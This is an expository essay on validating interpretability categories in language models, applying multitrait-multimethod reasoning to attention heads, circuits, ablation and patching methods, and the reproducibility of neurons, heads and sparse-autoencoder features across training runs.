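Two scores may correlate because they measure the same trait or because they come from the same kind of test. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed telling these explanations apart by measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

In one of their examples, a study of drives in animals, hunger and thirst were both measured with an activity wheel. The two measures correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each did with itself on a retest (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger measured on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box, where the animal has to cross a barrier to reach food. The wheel scores evidently depended heavily on something other than the particular drive, perhaps how much each animal tended to run.

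The same design works for attention heads. Suppose a researcher measures induction and retrieval in every head of a model, each in two ways. The attention measures are the prefix-matching score (induction) and the retrieval score (retrieval). For the ablation measures, the researcher removes one head at a time and records the accuracy lost on repeated random tokens (induction) and on questions about a planted sentence (retrieval). The table gives the correlations across heads, using invented numbers.

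| | Induction, by attention | Retrieval, by attention | Induction, by ablation | Retrieval, by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, by attention | (0.95) | | | |
| Retrieval, by attention | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| Induction, by ablation | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Retrieval, by ablation | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | (0.75) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, found by repeating each measurement on new prompts. The two measures of induction correlate at 0.45, and the two measures of retrieval at 0.40. Both correlations are well above zero, which is evidence of convergent validity (agreement between different methods about the same category). They are also higher than the correlations between measures that share neither category nor method, which are 0.20 and 0.25.

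The two attention measures correlate at 0.60 and the two ablation measures at 0.55, even though the measures in each pair are supposed to measure different things. This is poor discriminant validity, because the scores depend more on the method than on the category. Noise can't explain why the induction measures don't agree better, since measures with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.80 could correlate at up to $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.80} = 0.87$.

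Such a result could arise because a head that spends nearly all its attention on the start of the text will score low on every attention test, and removing a head with a large output may hurt performance on every task. Campbell and Fiske found that traits in psychology often failed this comparison too. They also wanted the traits to relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, but checking this takes at least three traits. Heads that link verbs to their subjects would make a good third category here, because they should have little to do with copying.

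Campbell and Fiske suggest three possible explanations when the two methods hardly agree: both methods may be inadequate, one may measure something other than the trait, or the trait may not be a single thing.

### Circuits that damage the wrong task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports data that look much like a failed multitrait-multimethod table. The study used two automated methods to extract circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and multiple-choice questions, in five models. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an index of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

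The circuits also failed a causal version of the test. With one method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. With the other, the gap was 5.4 points. For most tasks, though, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. These circuits would therefore have passed the test used in many studies of attention heads, which compare the top heads only with random ones.

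Much of the overlap came from whole feed-forward networks, which Li and Subramani treated as single components. In the two Gemma 2 models, these networks made up over 93% of the circuits from one method. Each model has 234 components, including 26 feed-forward networks, and the circuit for a single example contained the top 10%, or about 23 components. Two circuits of 23 feed-forward networks each would share at least 20 of them, whatever the tasks.

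By contrast, ablating circuits made of individual neurons reduced performance on their own task far more than on other tasks, but the circuits varied from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

### Quirke's evidence ladder

Researchers often combine several kinds of evidence when they assign a role to an attention head. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) arranges four of them in a ladder and shows that a head can pass the first three tests but fail the last.

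| Evidence | Experiment | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the head and see whether the task suffers | What information the head carries |
| Decodability | Use a linear probe to predict the task from the head's output | Whether the model uses that information |
| Repair in the same prompt | Remove the head, then restore its original output at some positions | Whether the output would do the same job in another prompt |
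| Transfer to another prompt | Insert the head's output from a prompt that asks for a different computation | Whether the effect extends to other prompts and models |

The study covers three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. It uses five task families: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and clock times. About eight of the 15 combinations of model and task family received the full transfer test with matched controls.

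Quirke first looked for heads whose removal damaged one family of tasks more than the others. In the worked example, removing five heads from the Qwen model lowered the log-probability of the right answer to clock-time questions by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for any other family. The leading head was in the first layer. Restoring its output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. Simple probes on the selected heads' outputs could also distinguish the task families.

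This head seemed a good candidate for carrying an instruction such as "add". To test this, Quirke took the head's output from a prompt that asked the model to add a time and inserted it into a similar prompt about subtraction. The log-probability of the answer to the addition prompt rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely, which would look like a successful transfer if there were no control.

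In the control, both prompts required the same computation, so there was no change of operation to transfer. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer still rose by 1.338, slightly more than before, and the log-probabilities of irrelevant candidate answers rose too. The patch had evidently moved general information about the source prompt, not the operation of addition.

Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the tests for necessity, decodability and repair at the prompt positions, but none transferred a computation cleanly. Some had broad effects, like those of the clock-time head, and others did almost nothing. One head that mattered for properties of digits in the Llama model changed the log-probability of the source answer by just 0.001.

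A transfer test can also fail because the method is too weak, so the study includes positive controls. When a prompt left the task unclear, adding a known function vector to the Qwen model raised its success rate on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800. A second positive control used tiny transformers trained to add and subtract. The models from all three training runs learned the task, but only one developed a compact internal state that could override the requested operation. In that model, the intervention raised the rate of successful overrides from 0.04 to 0.94, while the strongest control intervention of the same size reached 0.33.

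These controls show that the method can work, but not that it would have detected an instruction carried by an attention head in a large model. The same function vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly included an instruction to make the opposite comparison. A real, usable state can therefore fail a transfer test if the prompt already contains a competing instruction. The instruction might also be in a feed-forward network, in a direction of the residual stream, or spread over several heads. Quirke acknowledges that a failed transfer doesn't prove the state is absent.

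A negative result can at least limit how large an effect could be. In a further experiment on the Qwen model, Quirke tried to switch between addition and subtraction inside longer sums by adding a direction to the residual stream. In 32 trials the model never gave the answer for the other operation. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/32} \approx 0.109$$

so a success rate much above 11% is unlikely for that direction and layer. The transfer results for individual heads have no such intervals. They also come from hand-written prompts, with only 25 items per family.

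Not every category requires transfer. A head can be necessary for clock times even if it carries nothing reusable. The claim that a head signals the model to add is stronger, and it predicts that moving the head's output should sometimes make a model add.

### Heads that cause and heads that represent

Function vector (FV) heads are identified by a form of transfer, in which inserting their average output helps a model do a task when the examples in the prompt are scrambled. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) examines whether these heads represent a task independently of how the prompt presents it.

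They used seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms and past tenses, and wrote prompts for each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions involving another language, and multiple choice. They ranked the heads of four models in two ways. The first was the patching test for FV heads. The second was representational similarity analysis, which works as follows:

1. Record a head's output on every prompt.
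2. Calculate how similar its outputs are for each pair of prompts.
3. Make a second table that contains 1 if two prompts share a concept and 0 if they don't.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two tables.

A head scores highly if it gives similar outputs for "antonym" prompts in every format and different outputs for other concepts. Opiełka and colleagues call the summed output of the top heads a concept vector.

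The two rankings picked out largely different heads:

| Model | Heads | Shared in the two top 20s | Shared in the two top 100s | Expected by chance in the top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

The longer lists share about three to seven times as many heads as unrelated lists would, so the two properties are not independent. Some of this overlap may be because both kinds of head tend to be in similar layers. But the short lists are more relevant, since only a few heads have a measurable causal effect, and the short lists barely overlap. Patching between different formats also identified the usual FV heads, so the result doesn't depend on patching within one format.

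Function vectors and concept vectors also behaved differently. In one experiment, the prompt given to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". Adding the function vector from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French prompts made the beginnings of French words more likely, and the one from multiple-choice prompts made an opening bracket more likely. The concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from.

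Concept vectors could strengthen a concept that was already present, but they had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the task. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the task while the FV heads carry it out, or that the concept heads may be a backup that the model doesn't normally need. They haven't tested either idea. They required a head to represent all seven concepts at once, so they could have missed heads that specialise in one.

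"Heads that represent the task" is too vague to be a category, because it could mean either the heads that make the model do the task or the heads that respond to the task in the same way in every format. An experiment that finds one group will mostly miss the other.

### Four tests of one label

In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply construct validity to a language model. They study a direction in the residual stream that seems to represent valence, meaning how good or bad an outcome is. The label has practical consequences because some researchers want to use such directions as indicators of an AI system's welfare.

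The models moved through a maze described in text. At a fixed point, a wind carried them onto a tile worth plus or minus 15 points. In half the runs, the models were told three steps in advance that this would happen. Li and colleagues found the direction by subtracting the average activation after bad outcomes from the average after good ones. They measured how well it separates the two with the AUROC, the probability that a random good outcome gets a higher reading than a random bad one (0.5 is chance).

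The convergent test was based on the expectation that a direction found using numeric scores should also work when a sentence gives the same information. The direction kept at least 87% of its advantage over chance in every model. In Qwen3-4B, the AUROC fell from 0.670 to 0.648.

For the discriminant test, they varied whether the outcome was announced, which shouldn't matter if the direction measures the outcome itself. They found the direction in runs with an announcement and applied it to runs without one, where the models received the same numerical report of the score. The direction kept only 24% to 55% of its advantage over chance. In Qwen3-4B, the AUROC fell from 0.830 to 0.580. The reading therefore depended on both the outcome and how the model had learned of it.

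The nomological test checked whether the direction behaves as theory predicts. If it tracks anticipated value, the gap between good and bad outcomes should grow as the wind approaches. The gap grew in three models but shrank in Gemma. The direction should also help predict future reward, but before further training it added almost nothing to predictions based on other information.

In the causal test, pushing Qwen3-4B along the direction changed 3.8% of its actions, while pushes of the same size in random directions changed at most 1%. But removing the direction barely reduced the difference in behaviour between good and bad announcements, from 0.313 to 0.303, so the model's normal response to the announcement did not depend much on the direction at the layer tested.

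After Li and colleagues trained the model on mazes with reinforcement learning, the direction predicted future reward much better. Removing it at three layers reduced the effect of the announcements by 19%, compared with 2% before training. But the reading still depended on whether there had been an announcement. They conclude that the direction is related to value but isn't a pure measure of how good the outcome was.

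Whether this counts against the word "valence" depends on the theory of valence. Some psychologists hold that expectations are part of what makes an outcome feel good or bad, and on that view the announcement should matter. The evidence is also weaker in some models than it looks from the percentages. In Gemma, the direction had an AUROC of only 0.579 on the numerical reports, where chance is 0.5, so a percentage of its small advantage over chance means little.

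### When the rest of the model compensates

Kadem and Zheng describe a 2019 study in which Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 attention heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. Either most heads are unimportant or the rest of the model compensates when one is removed, as GPT-2 small did for its name mover heads.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing one attention layer made another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that rewards redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

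Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text and calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right logit, and the replacement adds nothing. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The head would look less than half as important if measured by ablation rather than by its direct effect.

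Self-repair was common in later layers, but it varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the logit even rose. Part of the self-repair occurs because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size before computing its logits. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the division magnifies everything that remains, even if no other component takes over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for around 30% of self-repair.

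Reporting a head's direct effect alongside its ablation effect makes hidden compensation easier to spot, although this misses heads that work through later components.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Every ablation replaces a component's output with something else, and the choice of replacement can change the result. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when models learn to reason, mean ablation lowered performance from about 60 to about 50 whether applied to a set of "reasoning" heads or to a comparison set, so it hardly distinguished them. The paper therefore used zero ablation, which also removes the heads' average output and so tests whether the model can perform without them.

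Replacing a head's output with zero or an average can itself affect the result. The head may never output zero, so later layers may fail because the input is strange rather than because information is missing. An average can reveal information about the prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that if one prompt is longer than all the others, the average at its last position is the head's output on that prompt. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another prompt, which is realistic but may introduce misleading information.

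The choice of ablation method matters more for some experiments than for others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed the components that seemed to matter for a prediction, and zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of one another. The paper then kept those components and replaced all the rest. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in only 3% with resampled values. Zeros inflated the survival rate because they also removed the components that normally push against the prediction.

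Some classifications stay the same when the ablation method changes. *Beyond Importance* (2026) gave each of two important groups of components in GPT-2 small the same role under zero ablation as under mean ablation, although the effect sizes differed. A category that appears under only one kind of ablation may be a product of the method.

### Patching a dormant route

Patching can produce the right behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with a network of three hidden units that simply copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

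$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

Only the third unit affects the output. The first unit varies with the input but is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero.

Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a run with input 6 into a run with input 2, changes the hidden values from (2, 0, 2) to (4, 2, 2). The variation in the disconnected unit has activated the dormant one. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, as if the input were 6, although the patch did not change the unit that carries the input.

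Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who received the drink. They searched one feed-forward network for a direction that encoded which name came first. Patching along that direction between prompts with the names in opposite orders cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. But patching the whole feed-forward network slightly increased that preference.

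The check is to split the direction into two parts. The network has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that lay among these, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed a similar check, going only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

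Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that the feed-forward network really contains two signals that normally cancel out, because their argument implies that almost any feed-forward network between two communicating components would contain such a pair. Researchers who divide attention heads into subspaces to explain overlapping categories should make the same check, since a search for the subspace with the largest effect can find a dormant route.

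### Copy suppression

Most interventions test a head on one task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to explain what one head, L10H7 in GPT-2 small, does on all kinds of text. The head was known to make the right answer less likely on certain tasks.

"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" proposes that attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small works in three steps. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because that word has just appeared. L10H7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

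The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token is among the ten that the head suppresses most when it attends to that token. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token makes the head attend more to it than to any other token.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from tokens that the model was already predicting strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' logits. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, $D_{\text{kept}}$, and compared this with the effect of mean-ablating the head's direct contribution, $D_{\text{removed}}$:

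$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

This is an unusually complete account of an attention head, though it leaves nearly a quarter of the effect unexplained. It also doesn't predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or how strongly. The detailed evidence comes from one head in one small model, although other models also showed signs of copy suppression.

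The account unites two categories that came from different tests. Wang and colleagues had found "negative name mover" heads, which lower the logit of the correct name, and Olsson and colleagues had described heads that do the opposite of induction. L10H7 scored higher than any other head in GPT-2 small on both behaviours. It seems to do the same thing in both settings, although it had looked like a head with two specialised functions.

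Copy suppression also explains some of the compensation, or self-repair, that makes ablation hard to interpret. If a researcher removes the name mover heads, the model predicts the name less strongly, so L10H7 suppresses it less. L10H7 and a similar head account for 39% of the self-repair on that task. Backup heads, which copy the name, also contribute. Grouping heads by how much they helped after the ablation would put both types in one category, even though the backup heads promote the name and the other two suppress it.

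## Testing whether a category recurs across models and training runs

In 2008 Kenneth Kendler and Peter Zachar asked which medical diagnoses would reappear if human history restarted from 10,000 years ago, adapting a question Stephen Jay Gould had asked about evolution. Aftab writes in *An Analysis of Objectivity in the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology* that diabetes and stroke would reliably reappear, because they depend on biological regularities, but that the DSM probably wouldn't. Broad groups of disorders, which clinicians diagnose more consistently, seem more likely to reappear than narrow ones.

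Researchers can test whether a category recurs by retraining the language model. The weakest test changes only the random seed, which sets the initial weights, and keeps the architecture and training text the same. If a category appears in one run but not in the next, it is probably an accident of the first run. One that recurs might still depend on the architecture or the text, so a stricter test changes those too.

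### What has to recur

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the fifth head of one model has no special connection with the fifth head of another. A researcher therefore has to say what should come back. For induction heads, it could be any of these:

| What should recur | Test on a retrained model |
|---|---|
| The score | About as many heads pass the same test at the same cut-off |
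| The mechanism | The heads that pass again rely on the output of previous-token heads |
| The position | The heads are at a similar depth |
| The relation to other categories | The heads again form before the function vector (FV) heads and have above-average FV scores |

If a retrained model's induction heads were in its last layers, that would refute a claim that induction heads occur earlier in the network, but the category would still hold.

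A category can also recur when its individual members don't, because two models can both contain components of the same kind without a one-to-one match between them. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) distinguishes four senses in which two models can be alike. They may produce the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, represent the same information, or contain individual components that do the same specialised job. Most replication studies look for matching components, which is a stricter test than many categories need.

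### Neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 medium, trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. The best of 98,304 candidates will correlate fairly well by luck alone, so they ran the same search on random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. The mixtures contain roughly the same information, but no longer in separate neurons. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

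$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

where $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with a random mixture.

Only 1,253 neurons, or 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues admit that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, and the share depends heavily on it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on GPT-2 small in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*. At the latest training point they examined, 11.3% of neurons passed at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6, so most neurons lacked a close counterpart even at the lowest threshold.

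Over 80% of the neurons that passed at one checkpoint also passed at a later one, so the matches are not flukes of one moment in training. Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing the recurring neurons changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing all the others. This is hard to believe as it stands, because the others make up about 94% of the model's neurons and removing so many should do severe damage. The result needs repeating with a random set of the same size.

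Gurnee and colleagues sorted the recurring neurons into families. Unigram neurons respond to a particular word or part of a word. Alphabet neurons, a subgroup, respond to a single letter, and 18 of the 26 letters had at least one that recurred. Other families respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammar such as plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada. The researchers found the families by inspecting many neurons and then running several hundred automatic tests, based on properties of tokens and on labels from a grammar-tagging program. The list therefore partly reflects what the tests covered.

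The best evidence in this study that categories recur comes from classifying neurons by their weights alone, which doesn't require matching neurons between models. Gurnee and colleagues identified prediction neurons, which raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons, which lower it. In all five versions of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common after about the middle layer, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. The categories and their positions recurred across seeds and architectures, even though few individual neurons had a counterpart.

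### Attention heads

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. They repeated the training 50 times for each configuration with two, four or eight layers, and five times for each with twelve. They compared two heads by computing the cosine similarity of their attention patterns on the same prompts. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other runs, and defined the head's stability as the average of those similarities.

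Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Letting a head match heads in any layer of the other model raised stability slightly, but the middle layers were still the least stable. This weakens claims about particular heads, because many of the named types, including filter heads and FV heads, are concentrated in the middle layers.

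The dip may partly come from the measure, however. Bali and colleagues also found that middle-layer heads differ most from the other heads in their own layer. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same attention pattern, each will closely match a head in another run whatever its function, an advantage that eight distinct heads don't have. Subtracting the average similarity to the heads that don't match would help correct for this, much as the random mixtures did for neurons.

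The training method also affects how well a model's heads recur. Replacing the optimiser Adam with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models, and the models still predicted text about as well. A type of head might therefore recur in one laboratory's models but not in another's, even if the models perform equally well.

Bali and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. This is plausible, but they compared the streams with a different measure that ignores rotations of the space, so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale. They also didn't label the heads by function, so their study can show whether individual heads have similar counterparts in retrained models, but not whether those models contain about as many induction heads.

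Changing the architecture is a harder test. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) examined a model with multi-head latent attention, a design from DeepSeek in which all the heads in a layer draw on one compressed summary of each earlier token. The model has 24 layers of eight heads each, and all five induction heads they detected were in layer 12.

The chance that five heads out of 192 would all share a layer if placed at random is less than one in a million, but induction heads aren't placed at random in standard models either. S and colleagues suggest that the shared summary makes induction in one layer efficient. They acknowledge that they have little evidence for this, because they trained one model from one seed and had no standard model of the same size and training data to compare it with. They also warn against treating the number 12 as a property of the architecture.

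The five heads had induction scores of 0.19 to 0.25 on short children's stories. The model would have no induction heads under the cut-off of 0.3 that Fittschen and colleagues used on random sequences. Ordinary stories offer fewer chances for induction, so the scores aren't directly comparable. A replication should use the standard test. The claim about the architecture would be much stronger if models trained from several new seeds each had their induction heads in a single layer, even if that layer differed between seeds, and matched standard models did not.

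### Features from different dictionaries

Features can also vary with the seed of the sparse autoencoder, even when the language model stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both when they compared the vectors that detect features and when they compared the vectors that write them back.

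Paulo and Belrose trained a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of them also appeared in a dictionary trained from a second random seed. For Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 33,000 features, the share was 42%. The share of features found in just one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained, and with nine seeds it was still about 35% for Pythia. Earlier studies had reported over 90% agreement, but they used smaller dictionaries and a different type of autoencoder, both of which Paulo and Belrose found to increase the overlap.

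Features that appear in only one dictionary tend to have worse descriptions, but some are meaningful and have very good ones. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in the other dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that a feature would recur in another run.

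Changing the size of the dictionary causes further problems, including feature splitting. In a larger dictionary, for example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

Feature absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over part of what a general feature represents. Suppose an autoencoder's dictionary has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". Both apply to "lion", but training penalises the autoencoder for activating more features than it needs. It can activate one fewer by adding the information about the letter L to the "lion" feature and leaving the general feature inactive. The general feature then responds to words that start with L, except for "lion" and any others whose specific features have absorbed the same information.

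*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both effects on first-letter features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. To detect splitting, the researchers trained probes to recognise a word's first letter from a limited number of features. Adding a second feature made the probe for L much better, a sign that the function had split, but hardly helped the probe for N. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. Two researchers looking for "first-letter features" in the same model could therefore get different lists just because their dictionaries differ in size, and some features on each list would have unexplained exceptions.

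In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the reconstruction of the model's activations, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others made the reconstruction worse because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already represented.

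"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The second autoencoder broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Autoencoders may learn such combined features because training penalises the number of active features. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features needs two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary of nine can have a feature for each combination and use only one. A larger dictionary is therefore more complete, but its features may be less atomic, so increasing its size is unlikely to yield a canonical set.

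### What an untrained model can rule out

Retraining a model shows whether a category recurs, but the category could recur because of the text or the architecture even if the model learned nothing. An untrained model is a good control for this.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of features from each, then used the descriptions to predict whether the tokens marked in a text were those on which a feature was active. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. When they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

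A random network's features probably score well because the network still passes on a good deal of information about its input. If "Tuesday" always enters as the same vector, some direction in a later layer will probably respond to it, and "the word Tuesday" is an easy description to write and check. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects learned computation. The comparison also doesn't show that the trained model's features are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim this.

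Trained and random models did differ on another measure, the entropy of the tokens that activate a feature, which is low if the feature responds to only one or a few tokens. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. A high description score therefore would not support a claim that a model has features for single words, but a claim about features for abstract topics in late layers could beat the untrained baseline. Beating the baseline would show that training made a difference, but not that the researcher had named the difference correctly.

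In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but made the dictionary partly random. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for the quality of descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries. On causal editing, which tests whether changing features has the intended effect on the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary dictionaries.

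The restricted dictionary is only partly random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction. Comparing seeds should still expose the dictionary's failure, which the usual scores miss. If two such features start from unrelated random directions and both move as far as they can towards the same true feature, the cosine similarity between them is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the threshold of 0.7 for a shared feature.

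### The case for features

Trained models do better than random ones in some of these comparisons. Heap and colleagues cite a study of one-layer transformers in which description scores clearly separated trained models from random ones, and another in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. The gap was also wider for small models in their own results.

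Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and counted, for each feature, how many of the other 95 contained a similar one. On average, about 75% did. Many features recurred in almost every dictionary, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps partly because the dictionaries were smaller and only one of each feature's two vectors had to match.

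Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Most of what a dictionary contributes may therefore come from features that would recur in another training run. Unstable features often responded to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

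Gerasimov and colleagues argue that even the unstable features reflect something reproducible, because the unstable features of two dictionaries may be different ways of dividing up the same subspace. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one dictionary did almost as well on another, which supports this. But the unstable features spread over roughly 59% to 65% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance in any set of directions, so some agreement between seeds is guaranteed.

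Others defend features as tools. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a pragmatically useful decomposition. This is Zachar's idea of practical kinds applied to features. It is a reasonable defence of using features to search for problems in a model, but accepting it means giving up on listing everything the model represents.

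### Development as a basis for classification

Biologists who adopted cladistics classified organisms by descent rather than overall similarity. A researcher with saved checkpoints could similarly try grouping attention heads by how they developed during training.

Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight checkpoints in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and FV heads after about 16,000. Many of the heads that became FV heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their FV scores rose. None of the heads that finished as induction heads had shown a strong FV score earlier in training.

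The top 2% of heads in these models is only about 63 induction heads, so "never" is based on a few dozen cases, all from one family of models. A change from FV head to induction head was also less likely because induction scores had stopped rising long before FV heads appeared.

Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. Induction may be a stepping stone to the more effective FV mechanism, which then replaces it. Or the head may perform both functions, with its induction score falling as its attention spreads over more kinds of target. They prefer the first explanation, partly because removing FV heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. The way the induction score is measured is another reason to doubt the second. It uses repeated random tokens, where there is no task for an FV head to encode, so a head that could still do induction should do it there. However, some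 FV heads never had high induction scores, so induction can't be a necessary step for every head. A direct test would be to block induction heads during training and see whether FV heads still form.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* classifies heads by their whole history. It uses a measure of how much information a head's weights contain:

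$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $\ell_n(w^*)$ is the model's current loss on $n$ samples, $\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]$ is the average loss after small random changes to that head's weights, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. If nearly any small change makes the model worse, the weights have to be precise and the value is high.

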